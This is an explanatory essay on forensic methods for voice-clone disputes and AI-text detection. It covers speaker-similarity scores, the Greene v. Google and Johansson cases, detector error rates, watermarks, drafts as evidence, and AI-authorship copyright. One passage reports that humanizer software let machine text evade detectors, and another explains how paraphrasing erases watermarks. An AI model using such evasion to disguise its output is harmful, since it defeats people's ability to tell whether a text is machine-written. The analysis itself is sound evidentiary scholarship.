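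The analyst first removes music, silence and other people's speech from the disputed recording and from recordings of the known speaker. A neural network then converts each recording into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding, the voice equivalent of the author embeddings used on text. Recordings of the same person should have similar embeddings.

Software then compares the two lists. According to *CoLMbo-SV* (2026), one common measure is cosine similarity. For lists **a** and **b**, it is

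similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The top of the fraction comes from multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings often contain 192 or 256 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

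Similarity scores run from −1 to 1, and a probability cannot be negative, so a score of 0.60 does not mean there is a 60% chance that one person produced both recordings. The usual range of scores also varies from one network to another. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises comparing a score with those that genuine recordings of the same speaker get when compared with one another.

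*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) explains that a resemblance between two voices means little if the features they share are common in the relevant population. The analyst therefore has to calibrate the comparison score, as when comparing scripts.

Suppose, to invent an example, that an analyst compares 1,000 AI voices with the people they imitate, and 300 pairs score close to 0.60. The analyst then compares 1,000 AI voices with presenters they do not imitate, and 3 pairs score close to 0.60. The likelihood ratio is

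0.300 / 0.003 = 100.

If the analyst instead used presenters whom listeners had already mistaken for the AI voice, perhaps 100 of the 1,000 unrelated pairs would score close to 0.60. The likelihood ratio would then be only 3.

The test recordings also need to resemble the real ones in length, sound quality and speaking style. Otherwise, models can treat differences between the recordings as differences between voices. Carbonneau and colleagues showed this by dividing one person's recordings into two groups and measuring how often seven models could tell the groups apart. Because both groups contained the same voice, the error rate should have been 50%, the same as guessing. When one group contained the short clips and the other the long ones, the error rate fell to between 30% and 39%. When they added moderate background noise to one copy of the recordings, it fell to between 15% and 38%.

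This problem could hurt a speaker with a good claim, because a clean synthetic voice might get a low score against a noisy radio archive even if its maker had copied the speaker. Changing the balance of bass and treble also affected the scores, but Carbonneau and colleagues largely corrected for this by matching the balance of the two sets before comparing them.

An average error rate may not apply to a particular speaker, either. *CoLMbo-SV* cites a forensic study from 2024 in which the system performed much worse for a minority of speakers than it did overall.

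### Timbre and delivery

Speaker embeddings can test Greene's allegation about the sound of his voice much better than his allegation about cadence and mannerisms. Carbonneau and colleagues could predict a recording's average pitch and several measures of voice quality fairly well from its embedding, but not its speaking rate, the length of its sounds, or how much its pitch and loudness varied. An actor with the right timbre could therefore score well while speaking at a very different pace from the person imitated.

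Listeners may pay more attention to delivery than the software does. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) asked people how they had decided whether two recordings came from the same person, and the most common answer was inflection.

Carbonneau and colleagues propose a separate measure of rhythm. Software divides speech into groups of similar sounds, plus silences, and records how long each sound or silence lasts. It then compares the full range of durations in two sets of recordings. The measure captures more than how fast someone talks, since the average distance was about 2 between two sets by the same speaker and 18 between different speakers with nearly identical speaking rates.

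Most of that difference came from silences. Podcast editors shorten pauses, so a comparison of two finished episodes might partly measure the editing. The speakers in the experiment were also reading prepared sentences, so an analyst would need to test the method on conversation before using it in a dispute.

Fillers such as "um" are part of both the script and the delivery. An analyst can count them in a transcript but needs the recording to hear their timing and pitch. Because NotebookLM's hosts and thousands of real presenters all use fillers to sound conversational, the presence of an "um" is weak evidence of whom the software imitates.

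### The score in Greene's complaint

In *David L. Greene v. Google LLC, and Alphabet Inc* (2026), Greene relies on an analysis by an unnamed company whose software searches the internet for deepfakes. The company compared the voice of NotebookLM's male host with recordings of Greene from *Morning Edition* and *Left, Right & Center*. According to the complaint, the result was a "confidence rating of 53-60%" that Google used Greene's voice to train its software. The scale runs from −100% to 100%, and the company regards anything above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker.

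An email from the company, attached to the complaint, shows that the percentages are similarity scores from four models, multiplied by 100. A score of 0.60 became 60% "confidence", although nothing in the email converts similarity into a probability. Just as importantly, the models compared two voices, but the complaint presents their scores as confidence about training.

An independent study, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), gives some idea of how well these models work. It tested eleven speech models on recordings and clones of 100 public figures and reported each model's equal error rate. This is the error rate at the cutoff where the model wrongly accepts different speakers as the same person as often as it wrongly rejects the same speaker. The table shows the study's results beside three of the four models' scores in Greene's exhibit. The fourth model scored 0.56.

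| Model | Greene and the AI host | Error rate on real voices | Error rate on clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeSpeaker | 0.61 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| TitaNet | 0.60 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| SpeechBrain | 0.53 | 1.6% or 11.1% | 4.6% or 16.0% |

SpeechBrain is a toolkit with several models, and it has two error rates because Tang and Groh tested two of them. The x-vector model made more than three times as many errors on clones as ECAPA-TDNN. It is unclear from the exhibit which model the company used.

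At the cutoff that gives a 3% error rate, TitaNet accepts 97% of clones of the right speaker and 3% of clones of someone else, so acceptance has a likelihood ratio of about 32, which is high enough to be useful. But the company's cutoff of 0.50 may not produce this error rate. Tang and Groh also compared each speaker with others of the same gender, broad age group and accent group, without choosing people who sounded especially alike. Greene needs a harder test, because the rival explanation is an actor with a similar voice.

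Barrington and colleagues recorded 220 Americans and used TitaNet to find the person whose voice was closest to each speaker's. These closest matches had an average similarity of 0.6, the same as TitaNet's score for Greene and the AI host. So even in a group of only 220, the typical speaker sounded about as similar to a stranger, by TitaNet's measure, as the host does to Greene. The comparison is imperfect because Barrington and colleagues matched people reading the same short text, which may have raised their scores. But it is a good reason not to treat 0.60 as proof that one voice came from the other.

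Greene was also chosen for the comparison because people had already noticed the resemblance. Friends and reviewers had, in effect, picked him as one of the closest matches among the many broadcasters they remembered. A high score confirms the resemblance they heard, but it is less surprising than it would have been for a presenter chosen at random.

As controls, the company compared NotebookLM's male host with four other men from NPR, and none scored above 0.35. It also compared Greene with one of them, A Martínez, and got scores of 0.34 and 0.24. These controls are helpful because they suggest that the models were not simply responding to the sound of public radio. But nobody had picked the four men for sounding like the AI host, so their low scores do not show how a real sound-alike would score. The company also compared two women with NotebookLM's female host, but those comparisons are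 much less relevant.

The most useful missing number may be the score between Greene's own recordings. If his voice on *Morning Edition* scored 0.85 against his voice on *Left, Right & Center*, the AI host's 0.60 would look like the score of a different person with a similar voice. If his recordings from the two programs scored only 0.62, the AI host would be almost as close to Greene's voice as those recordings are to each other.

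The analyst should also score dozens of other public-radio presenters, along with the technology podcaster Leo Laporte, whom some listeners thought they heard. The most important comparison is with the actor Google says it hired. If the host is much closer to that actor's ordinary speech than to Greene's, the score gives little support to the claim that Google must have used Greene's recordings. Google could provide the actor's recordings, and Greene's lawyers can demand them.

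After Google updated NotebookLM, Greene's side added another comparison by uploading two excerpts from *Left, Right & Center* and filing them with the AI hosts' discussions of them. The complaint includes no score for this comparison. A listener would hear Greene's subjects, and perhaps some of his phrases, in both the excerpts and the discussions, which could make the voices seem more alike. A discussion of an unrelated document would be a fairer test.

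The company's chief executive nevertheless gave a "confident opinion" that Google had trained its model on Greene's voice. The scores do not justify that much confidence, and no judge has tested the opinion yet.

### OpenAI's Sky and Scarlett Johansson

A 2024 laboratory analysis used a much larger comparison group. The actress Scarlett Johansson had accused OpenAI of copying her voice for Sky, one of five voices in ChatGPT. OpenAI denied it but withdrew Sky. At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University then compared Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses (*Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT*, NPR, 2024).

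Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky's than the voices of 98% of the other actresses were, but about a dozen actresses were at least as close. The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar to Sky than Johansson was. If Hathaway had made the accusation, the same analysis might have found an even closer match.

The researchers also measured individual features and found that Sky's voice was less breathy and slightly higher than Johansson's, and far more expressive than her normal speech. The estimated length of the vocal tract, the passage from the throat to the lips, was identical for the two voices. Visar Berisha, who led the work, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

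A separate analysis in IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) is compatible with this finding, although it may seem to contradict it. Another person's voice can be very similar to Johansson's without being a match.

Neither analysis could show whether OpenAI wanted that similarity. Johansson said that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, twice asked to license her voice. On the day OpenAI demonstrated the new assistant, Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays an AI. OpenAI replied that it had hired another actress months before Altman first contacted Johansson, and that Altman had not closely followed the casting. The dates support OpenAI's account, but the people choosing an actress could have had the film in mind before anyone contacted Johansson. Instructions to the casting team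 would be better evidence of intent than a more precise similarity score.

The 98% figure also depends on treating all 600 actresses as plausible alternatives. A company looking for a warm, conversational voice would favor actresses who have one, and Johansson might have stood out less if the analysis had included only them.

### How often do clones fool listeners?

Tang and Groh's main experiment was about what people hear. They played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The listeners made nearly 125,000 judgments:

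| Pair of recordings | Judged the same person |
|---|---|
| Two parts of one real recording | 91% |
| Two real recordings of one person | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 59% |
| Real recordings of two people | 26% |
| A real recording and a clone of someone else | 27% |

Listeners said "same" for 59% of the clones of the speaker, only 10 percentage points less often than for genuine recordings. But they also said "same" for 27% of the clones of someone else, so one listener's "same" has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2 (0.59 / 0.27). Agreement among several independent listeners would be more persuasive, though they might all be responding to the same misleading feature.

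Barrington and colleagues found a higher rate, with their 304 listeners mistaking a clone for the real person about 80% of the time. A typical participant correctly judged every pair of real recordings by one speaker, and confused two different speakers in 11% of trials. Those different speakers were the closest matches TitaNet had found, with an average similarity of 0.6. Most listeners could therefore tell apart voices that the software rated about as similar as Greene and the AI host.

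The experiments probably produced different results because they used different kinds of recordings. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded themselves through the same web application, often reading prepared sentences. Tang and Groh took real speech from different interviews and podcasts, where the speaker's mood, microphone and surroundings could change. This would explain why Tang and Groh's listeners also had more trouble with genuine recordings. The two studies also used different cloning systems, so we can't tell from their results whether clones are getting better or worse.

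Recognizing that a voice is synthetic is a different task. Barrington and colleagues played single recordings to another 300 people, who identified 61% of the clones as AI and 67% of the real voices as human. Guessing would have given 50%. People did somewhat better with longer recordings and unscripted speech, so a fake might be easier to detect in a full podcast episode than in a five-second clip.

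Listeners had even more trouble telling real voices from clones in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). When they heard the two mixed together, they called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human, a difference too small to show that they could tell them apart. Generic AI voices, which did not imitate anyone in particular, were easier to spot, and listeners called about 40% of them human.

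Listeners judged the same real voices to be human 81% of the time when Lavan and colleagues mixed them with generic AI voices instead of clones. A witness's opinion that a recording "sounds like AI" may therefore depend on what else the witness has just heard. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have made the real voices sound less natural than usual.

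These experiments provide limited evidence about how a host's regular audience would judge a clone. Lavan and colleagues tested only unfamiliar voices. In 78% of Tang and Groh's judgments, the listener could not name the speaker in the first recording, even when offered four names. People who hear a host every morning are better at recognizing that host across different recordings and might reject a clone that strangers accept. Tom Waits's case also depended on the judgment of listeners who knew the voice.

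Playing the real speaker first also makes the task easier than it would be for a NotebookLM user, who doesn't hear a sample of Greene before the AI host starts talking.

### Recognition, imitation and training

Greene's dispute involves three easily confused factual claims: that listeners would identify the AI host as Greene, that Google modeled the host on him, and that Google used his recordings in training. Any of them could be true without the other two.

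The best evidence of recognition is an unprompted listener survey, and similarity scores are a poor substitute. The best of Tang and Groh's eleven models, Resemblyzer, explained only 61% of the explainable variation in listeners' judgments. It had a 12% error rate at telling real speakers apart, while several models with error rates below 2% predicted listeners' judgments no better. A court should therefore not assume that the most accurate speaker-recognition system best predicts what people hear.

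Recognition also does not depend on how the company made the voice. Listeners may identify Greene in the voice of an actor who has never heard of him. A real clone may not sound like its source. When Tang and Groh paired speakers with their own clones, most listeners heard two different people in 26% of the pairs.

To prove that Google modeled the host on Greene, his lawyers need evidence that the resemblance was deliberate. A casting brief with his name in it would be best, but audition recordings could help. If the actor's audition scored 0.40 for similarity to Greene and the finished host scored 0.60 under the same recording conditions, something in the studio or the software made the voice more like Greene's, and Google would have to explain what. If the audition already scored 0.60, the actor may simply sound like him, and the lawyers would need to find out why Google chose that actor.

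The rejected candidates would also be informative. If Google auditioned 50 actors and ignored how they sounded when choosing one, it had a 1 in 50 chance of picking the actor who sounded most like Greene. The chance would be much higher if Google had asked for a relaxed public-radio voice without thinking of Greene.

Training on a speaker's voice is the hardest of the three claims to prove from sound. A company can train a general speech model on thousands of people and then use an actor for the voice that customers hear. Greene's recordings might have helped the model learn English pronunciation without making any host sound like him. MediaPost reported lawsuits by book narrators and others, who could be right that companies used their voices to develop AI even if no product imitates them.

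A company can also blend voices. Tang and Groh mixed clones of two speakers in different proportions and asked listeners to compare each blend with one of the original voices. When that voice made up about half of the blend, listeners answered "same" only 37% of the time, compared with 24% when it made up a tenth or less. A voice could therefore be half Greene's and most listeners would still think it was someone else's.

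Audio could be strong evidence of training if it reproduced something an imitator would have no reason to add, such as a cough from an old episode or the hum of a particular studio. Greene's complaint contains no such example, so he will probably need Google's dataset lists and download logs to prove that the company trained on his recordings.

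## How is it shown whether a person or a machine wrote a script?

Comparing voices cannot show whether a person or a machine wrote a script. A charge of plagiarism may depend on the answer, because many universities and publishers prohibit undisclosed machine writing. Ownership may also depend on it, because copyright in the United States covers only the parts of a script that a human wrote. A host who proves that a rival copied a monologue can therefore still lose if a model wrote it.

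The rival infringes copyright if the aunt routine takes protected expression from the label-maker monologue, whether a person or a model did the rewriting. People can falsely credit a machine with a script that a person wrote, as the *Dudesy* hosts did if their spokeswoman's later account is true.

### How detectors work

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a language model produced a text. Developers usually build one by training a program to separate human texts from machine texts. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) describes two versions of this approach. In one, the developer chooses which features of the text to measure, which makes a verdict easier to explain. In the other, a neural network learns patterns from the training texts. The network is usually slightly more accurate, but its accuracy can drop sharply on a genre or language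 model missing from those texts.

A common feature is perplexity, a text's unpredictability to a language model. If the model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens of a text, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125 have a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Machine text tends to have low perplexity because models favor probable words. A sponsor's message may also have low perplexity, whoever wrote it.

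Epoch AI, a research organization, explains that the commercial detector GPTZero uses perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across a text. Its competitor Pangram uses a neural network instead. Some people paste a text into ChatGPT and ask whether AI wrote it, but Hao warns that this is highly unreliable.

Whatever its method, a detector produces a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which a script is classed as machine-written. A lower cutoff catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human writing.

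### How often are detectors wrong?

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known writers, all from before 2022. Three language models wrote 297 passages from a plain request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". For another 297, the models received five passages by one of the writers and instructions to imitate that writer's style.

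| Detector | Human texts flagged | Plain AI texts missed | Imitations missed | Imitation blog posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 6% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 19% |

The imitations are the texts most like a disputed podcast script, and the detectors missed many more of them than of the plain texts. The detectors did worst on scientific writing, missing about a quarter of the imitations. Blog posts are probably more like a host's monologue than scientific writing is, but none of the detector tests described here used podcast scripts or transcripts. A producer who fine-tunes a model on a host's episodes might escape detection more often, since Pangram missed nearly all the passages from models fine-tuned on one author's books.

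A detector that makes no errors in a test may still make some in the long run. If Pangram wrongly flagged 0.6% of human texts in the long run, it would have about a 5% chance of classifying 495 independent human passages without a mistake. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts in a sample, but a detector with a true error rate of 1.5% would also have about a 5% chance of doing so.

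An earlier audit, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on machine-written counterparts. The Amazon reviews in the test averaged 80 words, close to the length of the 70-word label-maker monologue. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human reviews, Originality.ai 1.7% and GPTZero 2.4%. On passages under 50 words, Pangram largely kept its accuracy, but Jabarian and Imas judged the other two unsuitable.

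These figures make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best cutoff for each detector and genre using the same texts they measured errors on. Even with that advantage, an older open-source detector based on the RoBERTa network wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human texts, depending on the genre. A report that "an AI detector" flagged a script is therefore of little use without the product's name, version and cutoff.

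### Editing and paraphrasing

Many scripts mix human and machine writing. A host might write a monologue and then ask a model to tighten it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on the abstracts of 642 academic papers. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of each abstract, and separately to write a new abstract from the article.

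Pangram flagged more than 97% of the new abstracts written by the model, but it also flagged 64% of the 2013–2015 abstracts that the model had polished and 80% of the polished ones from 2023–2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49% of these two polished groups, respectively. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–2015, so both were responding to the model's involvement, but a flag could not show whether the model had written an abstract or polished it.

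Karr and colleagues describe the polishing as a stand-in for permitted assistance, which is generous because their prompt told the model to make the prose sound more human and to make at least some changes. A host's script might be flagged less often if the host only asked a model to correct commas.

They then put the texts through Undetectable AI, a humanizer (software that rewrites machine text to evade detectors). Afterward, Pangram and GPTZero missed at least 96% of the machine-written abstracts. In the 2025 audit, Pangram had caught most text from a different humanizer, StealthGPT. The two results are compatible because the products, versions and texts differed, but they show that a low score does not reliably show that a person wrote the text. Someone who openly used a model for polishing may be more likely to be flagged than someone who used one to write everything and then disguised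 the result.

Human editing can change a detector's score as well. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers of English with the versions that professional editors returned. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, a detector called MAGE wrongly flagged 16.7% of the originals and 7.6% of the edited versions as machine-written. The error rate of another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, rose from 25.2% on the originals to 31.6% on the edited versions.

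Non-native speakers have particular reason to distrust detectors. Mikros describes a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which one detector flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students as machine-written. The problem depends heavily on the product. Park and colleagues tested 13 detectors on the original manuscripts and found false-alarm rates ranging from 0% to 100%. They used each detector's standard settings, so the rates near 100% probably reflect unsuitable cutoffs. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, and the study did not include commercial detectors such as Pangram.

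Some detectors offer a "mixed" verdict for texts with both human and machine writing, but it is riskier to rely on than a clear "AI" verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-alarm rates for clear "AI" verdicts from GPTZero and Pangram. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted low-confidence ones. Hao concludes that no generally applicable method can reliably identify text of mixed origin. Yet many podcasters probably combine their own writing with AI text, and for copyright it matters which sentences the person wrote.

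Leading detectors often disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram had labeled as AI and 500 it had labeled as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labeled as AI and GPTZero labeled as human. Nobody knew whether a person or AI had written these articles, but GPTZero also missed about 15% of the fully generated abstracts in Karr and colleagues' test, so many of the disagreements may have been its misses.

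### What is a flag worth?

A podcast network receives 1,000 scripts, 100 of them machine-written. Its detector catches 90% of machine-written scripts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, so it flags 90 machine-written scripts and 18 of the 900 human ones. Of the 108 flagged scripts, 18, or one in six, were written by people.

A detector that flags 90% of machine-written scripts and 2% of human-written ones can be wrong about far more than 2% of the scripts it flags, depending on how common machine writing is. If only 10 of 1,000 scripts were machine-written, the detector would flag 9 of them and about 20 human-written ones, so more than two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. If half the scripts were machine-written, only about 2% of the flags would be wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45 in both cases.

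An AI detector's flag adds little evidence when the accuser already suspected the script because it "sounded like AI", since the same bland phrasing may have caused both the suspicion and the flag.

A flag is weaker evidence when someone has searched many scripts to find it. If a rival runs 200 episodes that a host wrote himself through a detector that wrongly flags 2% of human-written scripts, the rival should expect four false flags. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 98% (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). It would be misleading for the rival to show a court only the flagged episode, or for the host to try five detectors and disclose only the best result.

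### Watermarks and signed metadata

An AI company can make its output easier to identify by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can find later. Hao summarizes a common method for text, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding text to label part of the vocabulary "green". It then slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can repeat the labeling and count the green tokens.

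If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text should contain about 50% green tokens. For a text of *n* tokens containing *g* green ones, the test statistic is

*z* = (*g* − 0.5*n*) / (0.5√*n*).

Short jokes are hard to mark well because the same share of green tokens is weaker evidence in a shorter text. A 400-token script with 260 green tokens has a *z* of (260 − 200) / 10 = 6, and an unmarked script would have a *z* that high about once in a billion times. A 100-token monologue with the same share of green tokens, 65 of them, has a *z* of only 3, which would occur in an unmarked text about once in 740 times.

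Paraphrasing replaces green tokens with ordinary ones. If a rewrite reduced the 260 green tokens to 230, *z* would fall from 6 to 3. Hao points out that even modest editing can erase the signal, that watermarking requires the developer's cooperation, and that a user can choose a model without a watermark.

An audio watermark is an inaudible signal that the voice generator adds to the sound. Google has said that it puts one, called SynthID, into NotebookLM's conversations. Finding it in a clip would be good evidence that NotebookLM made the audio. The watermark would not help David Greene prove whose voice Google had imitated. In other products, where users can supply their own text, a watermark would not show who wrote the script. Heavy compression, added noise or re-recording through a loudspeaker may weaken the signal.

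C2PA, the main standard for signed metadata, lets a recorder or editing program attach a statement of how it made a file. The program calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash and the statement with a private key. Anyone can then check that the holder of the key signed this exact file. The signature doesn't prove that the statement is true, and even a true statement may not show who wrote the script. The metadata can accurately record that a device captured a host's speech at 9:14 on a Tuesday even if the host was reading a script from ChatGPT.

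Metadata is also easy to lose, because many programs and websites discard it when they convert a file. A missing watermark or signature is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the script. If only 10% of machine-written scripts carried a watermark that an analyst could still read, finding none would favor a human author by a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.90, or about 1.1.

### Drafts, logs and witnesses

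Records of how a script was written can be much better evidence than a detector's score. Suppose the host's document history shows the label-maker monologue growing over three evenings. The father labels his tools in the first draft, the next man "can find the salt" in a later one, and the cumin appears on the last night. Suppose the host also texted the line about the label maker to a producer the day after Christmas. A detector's score for the final 70 words would then add very little.

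Keystroke records are more detailed and show where a person paused, typed in bursts, or went back to revise. Hao reports that these patterns help distinguish composing a text from copying out a finished one. Most of the supporting research concerns supervised tests, where the examiner controls the software. A podcaster working at home has more opportunity to interfere with the record.

If all 70 words of the script appeared in a document within a second, that would show that somebody had pasted them. They might have come from a chatbot, the host's phone or a dictation program. If the host wrote or dictated them, the host should be able to produce the file they were copied from.

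An imitator can also fake drafts by asking a model for rougher versions of a finished script, or by using software that types text into a document with pauses and mistakes. A computer's clock can be wrong or changed, so dates stored on the imitator's own laptop are weaker evidence than those on a cloud company's servers. Messages to other people are harder to invent afterward, since the recipients have their own copies. Sending someone a file's hash can prove that the file existed by that date, but not who composed it.

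Prompt logs can show what the user asked for and what the model returned. A screenshot of one favorable exchange may leave out earlier ones, so the other side should ask for an export of the whole account or for the AI company's records. Logs can also weaken the case of the party who submits them. They may prove that a host wrote the best jokes and a model wrote everything else, or that the user pasted in a rival's transcript.

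A screen recording of a writing session shows when the text was typed and, if a camera was also running, who typed it. It cannot rule out that the writer was copying from a second screen out of view. Witnesses can fill such gaps. A co-writer who heard a bad early version of a joke can describe how it changed, although friends and employees have reasons to side with the writer. An improvised episode may never have had a script, in which case the unedited recording is the closest thing to a draft.

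A speaker who expects a dispute should save evidence before anyone complains. This includes the original files, unedited audio, complete chat histories, the model's name and version, and messages with collaborators. Printouts or exports alone are not enough, because copying a document into a new file often loses its editing history.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, a freshman with autism, submitted a history essay at Adelphi University in New York in November 2024. A tutor from the university's support program had helped him. His professor gave the essay a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a score of 100% from Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities. Newby denied it. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and each reported a 0% chance that AI had written it.

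Turnitin's percentage estimates how much of a document AI wrote, so a score of 100% does not mean it is certain that AI wrote the document. According to Newsday, Adelphi defended Turnitin as reliable and said that the professor had also relied on the essay's content and on ten years of grading.

The university found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Michael LaCombe, the official who issued the finding, then denied the appeal. In January 2026, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Justice Randy Marber of the state trial court in Nassau County annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record.

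Under New York law, a judge reviewing a private university's discipline asks only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. Marber therefore did not decide who wrote the essay or how accurate Turnitin is. Adelphi's code of conduct promised students a "meaningful opportunity to be heard" and an adviser of their choice. It also required a finding based on a preponderance of the information, meaning that the violation was more likely than not. Adelphi argued that a separate academic integrity code applied instead, but Marber held that both codes applied.

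By that measure Adelphi had made several mistakes. It had not let Newby consult an adviser, LaCombe had failed to consider the parents' detector results, and the appeal was not a real one because it went to the person who made the original decision. Marber also relied on an email in which the professor expressed surprise that the system had found Newby responsible by default and encouraged him to contest it. The judge thought this undermined the accusation, but that is open to question because the professor did not say that the essay was Newby's own work.

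The parents' results were not strong evidence either, because the parents had chosen the detectors and the decision does not show how accurate they were. But a decision-maker who treats one detector's score as important needs a reason to ignore two others. The tutor's account of how Newby wrote the essay might have been stronger evidence than all three scores. Karr and colleagues similarly recommend reviewing drafts, revision histories and the writer's own explanation before punishing anyone.

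The company GradPilot keeps a running list of American lawsuits over alleged AI cheating. Its *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) lists one win for a student, two for schools and three pending cases. According to the tracker, every decision so far has depended on procedure, and no court has held that using a detector is itself unlawful.

### *Shy Girl*

Publishers can act with fewer formalities. Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and Hachette planned to release it in the United States in May 2026. Readers had already begun to suspect AI use. The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use* quotes a one-star reviewer who was "pretty sure" of it, and a long Reddit thread followed. *Hachette Pulled a Novel Over AI Accusations* (2026), a blog post by the software company Writeo, reports that a detection company scored the manuscript as 78%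 machine-generated.

According to The Washington Times (2026), The New York Times presented Hachette with evidence about the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026, and the publisher canceled the American edition a day later, saying it had conducted a thorough review. Hachette also stopped selling the book in Britain. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*, citing the Times, reports that Hachette concluded that AI generated large portions of the text.

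Publishers Weekly (2026) reports that Ballard told the Times her writing was original, but that her account also involved a friend's editing. The editing could matter because a detector might well flag a human draft that someone had polished with a language model, as Pangram did with most of the polished abstracts. Earlier drafts could show whether the scenes and sentences existed before the editing, which a score of 78% could not.

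One commentator, quoted by Publishers Weekly, complained that Hachette had "sullied and cancelled" Ballard without giving her a chance to defend herself. A publisher's obligations to an author come mainly from their contract, and it may decide that a book has become too damaging to sell even if the evidence is uncertain. A cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of machine authorship than a court's finding.

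If Hachette sued Ballard for breaking a promise of originality, it would normally have to prove its allegation on the balance of probabilities to recover money. Ballard's lawyers could demand the detector reports and question the people who made the decision, and Hachette could demand her drafts. A standard of proof means little if nobody looks at the evidence on the other side, and although Adelphi's code used much the same standard as a court, it gave no power to compel evidence from outsiders.

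### Who owns a machine-written script?

American law is fairly settled that a work made entirely by a machine cannot be copyrighted. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture and named an AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its author. In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Proof of who made the picture was not an issue, because Thaler himself said that the machine had made it on its own.

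Most podcasters will have contributed more than Thaler did. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of the output. A person can still own words they wrote that remain recognizable in the output, as well as their creative changes to the machine's text and their creative selection or arrangement of it. The report is influential, but courts do not have to follow it.

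Jason Allen is challenging the Office's approach in a federal court in Colorado. He made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney and then edited the picture. According to Reed Smith, Allen told the Office that he had entered revisions and prompts at least 624 times but declined to disclose the prompts, calling them confidential. The Office asked to see the image before and after his edits. It was willing to register the edits if he disclaimed the rest, but he refused.

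Both sides have asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. Allen compares using AI to using a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) responds that he supplied ideas and chose among the results but didn't control the details, however much effort he put in. It also says the Office has registered thousands of works made with AI. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) listed the case as pending on May 28. The judge will review the refusal under a deferential standard similar to the one in Newby's case, so even a win for the Office might not settle how much control is enough.

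If the Copyright Office is right, a log of 624 prompts mainly proves that the user was persistent. Comparing the machine's output with the finished work is more useful because it shows what the person added. It therefore helps a podcaster to save the model's first version of a script as well as the final one.

Suppose a model writes 700 words of a 1,000-word script and the host writes the other 300. The host could register the script after disclaiming the model's text. If a rival copied only sentences from the model's text, the host would probably have no copyright claim over them, even with a log proving the copying. The host might have a claim if the rival also took a creative arrangement the host had devised.

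A rival might also try to defeat a host's claim by alleging that AI wrote the monologue. If the host's registration carries the presumption of validity, the rival has to rebut it. A single detector score would be weak evidence for that, particularly if the host has drafts.

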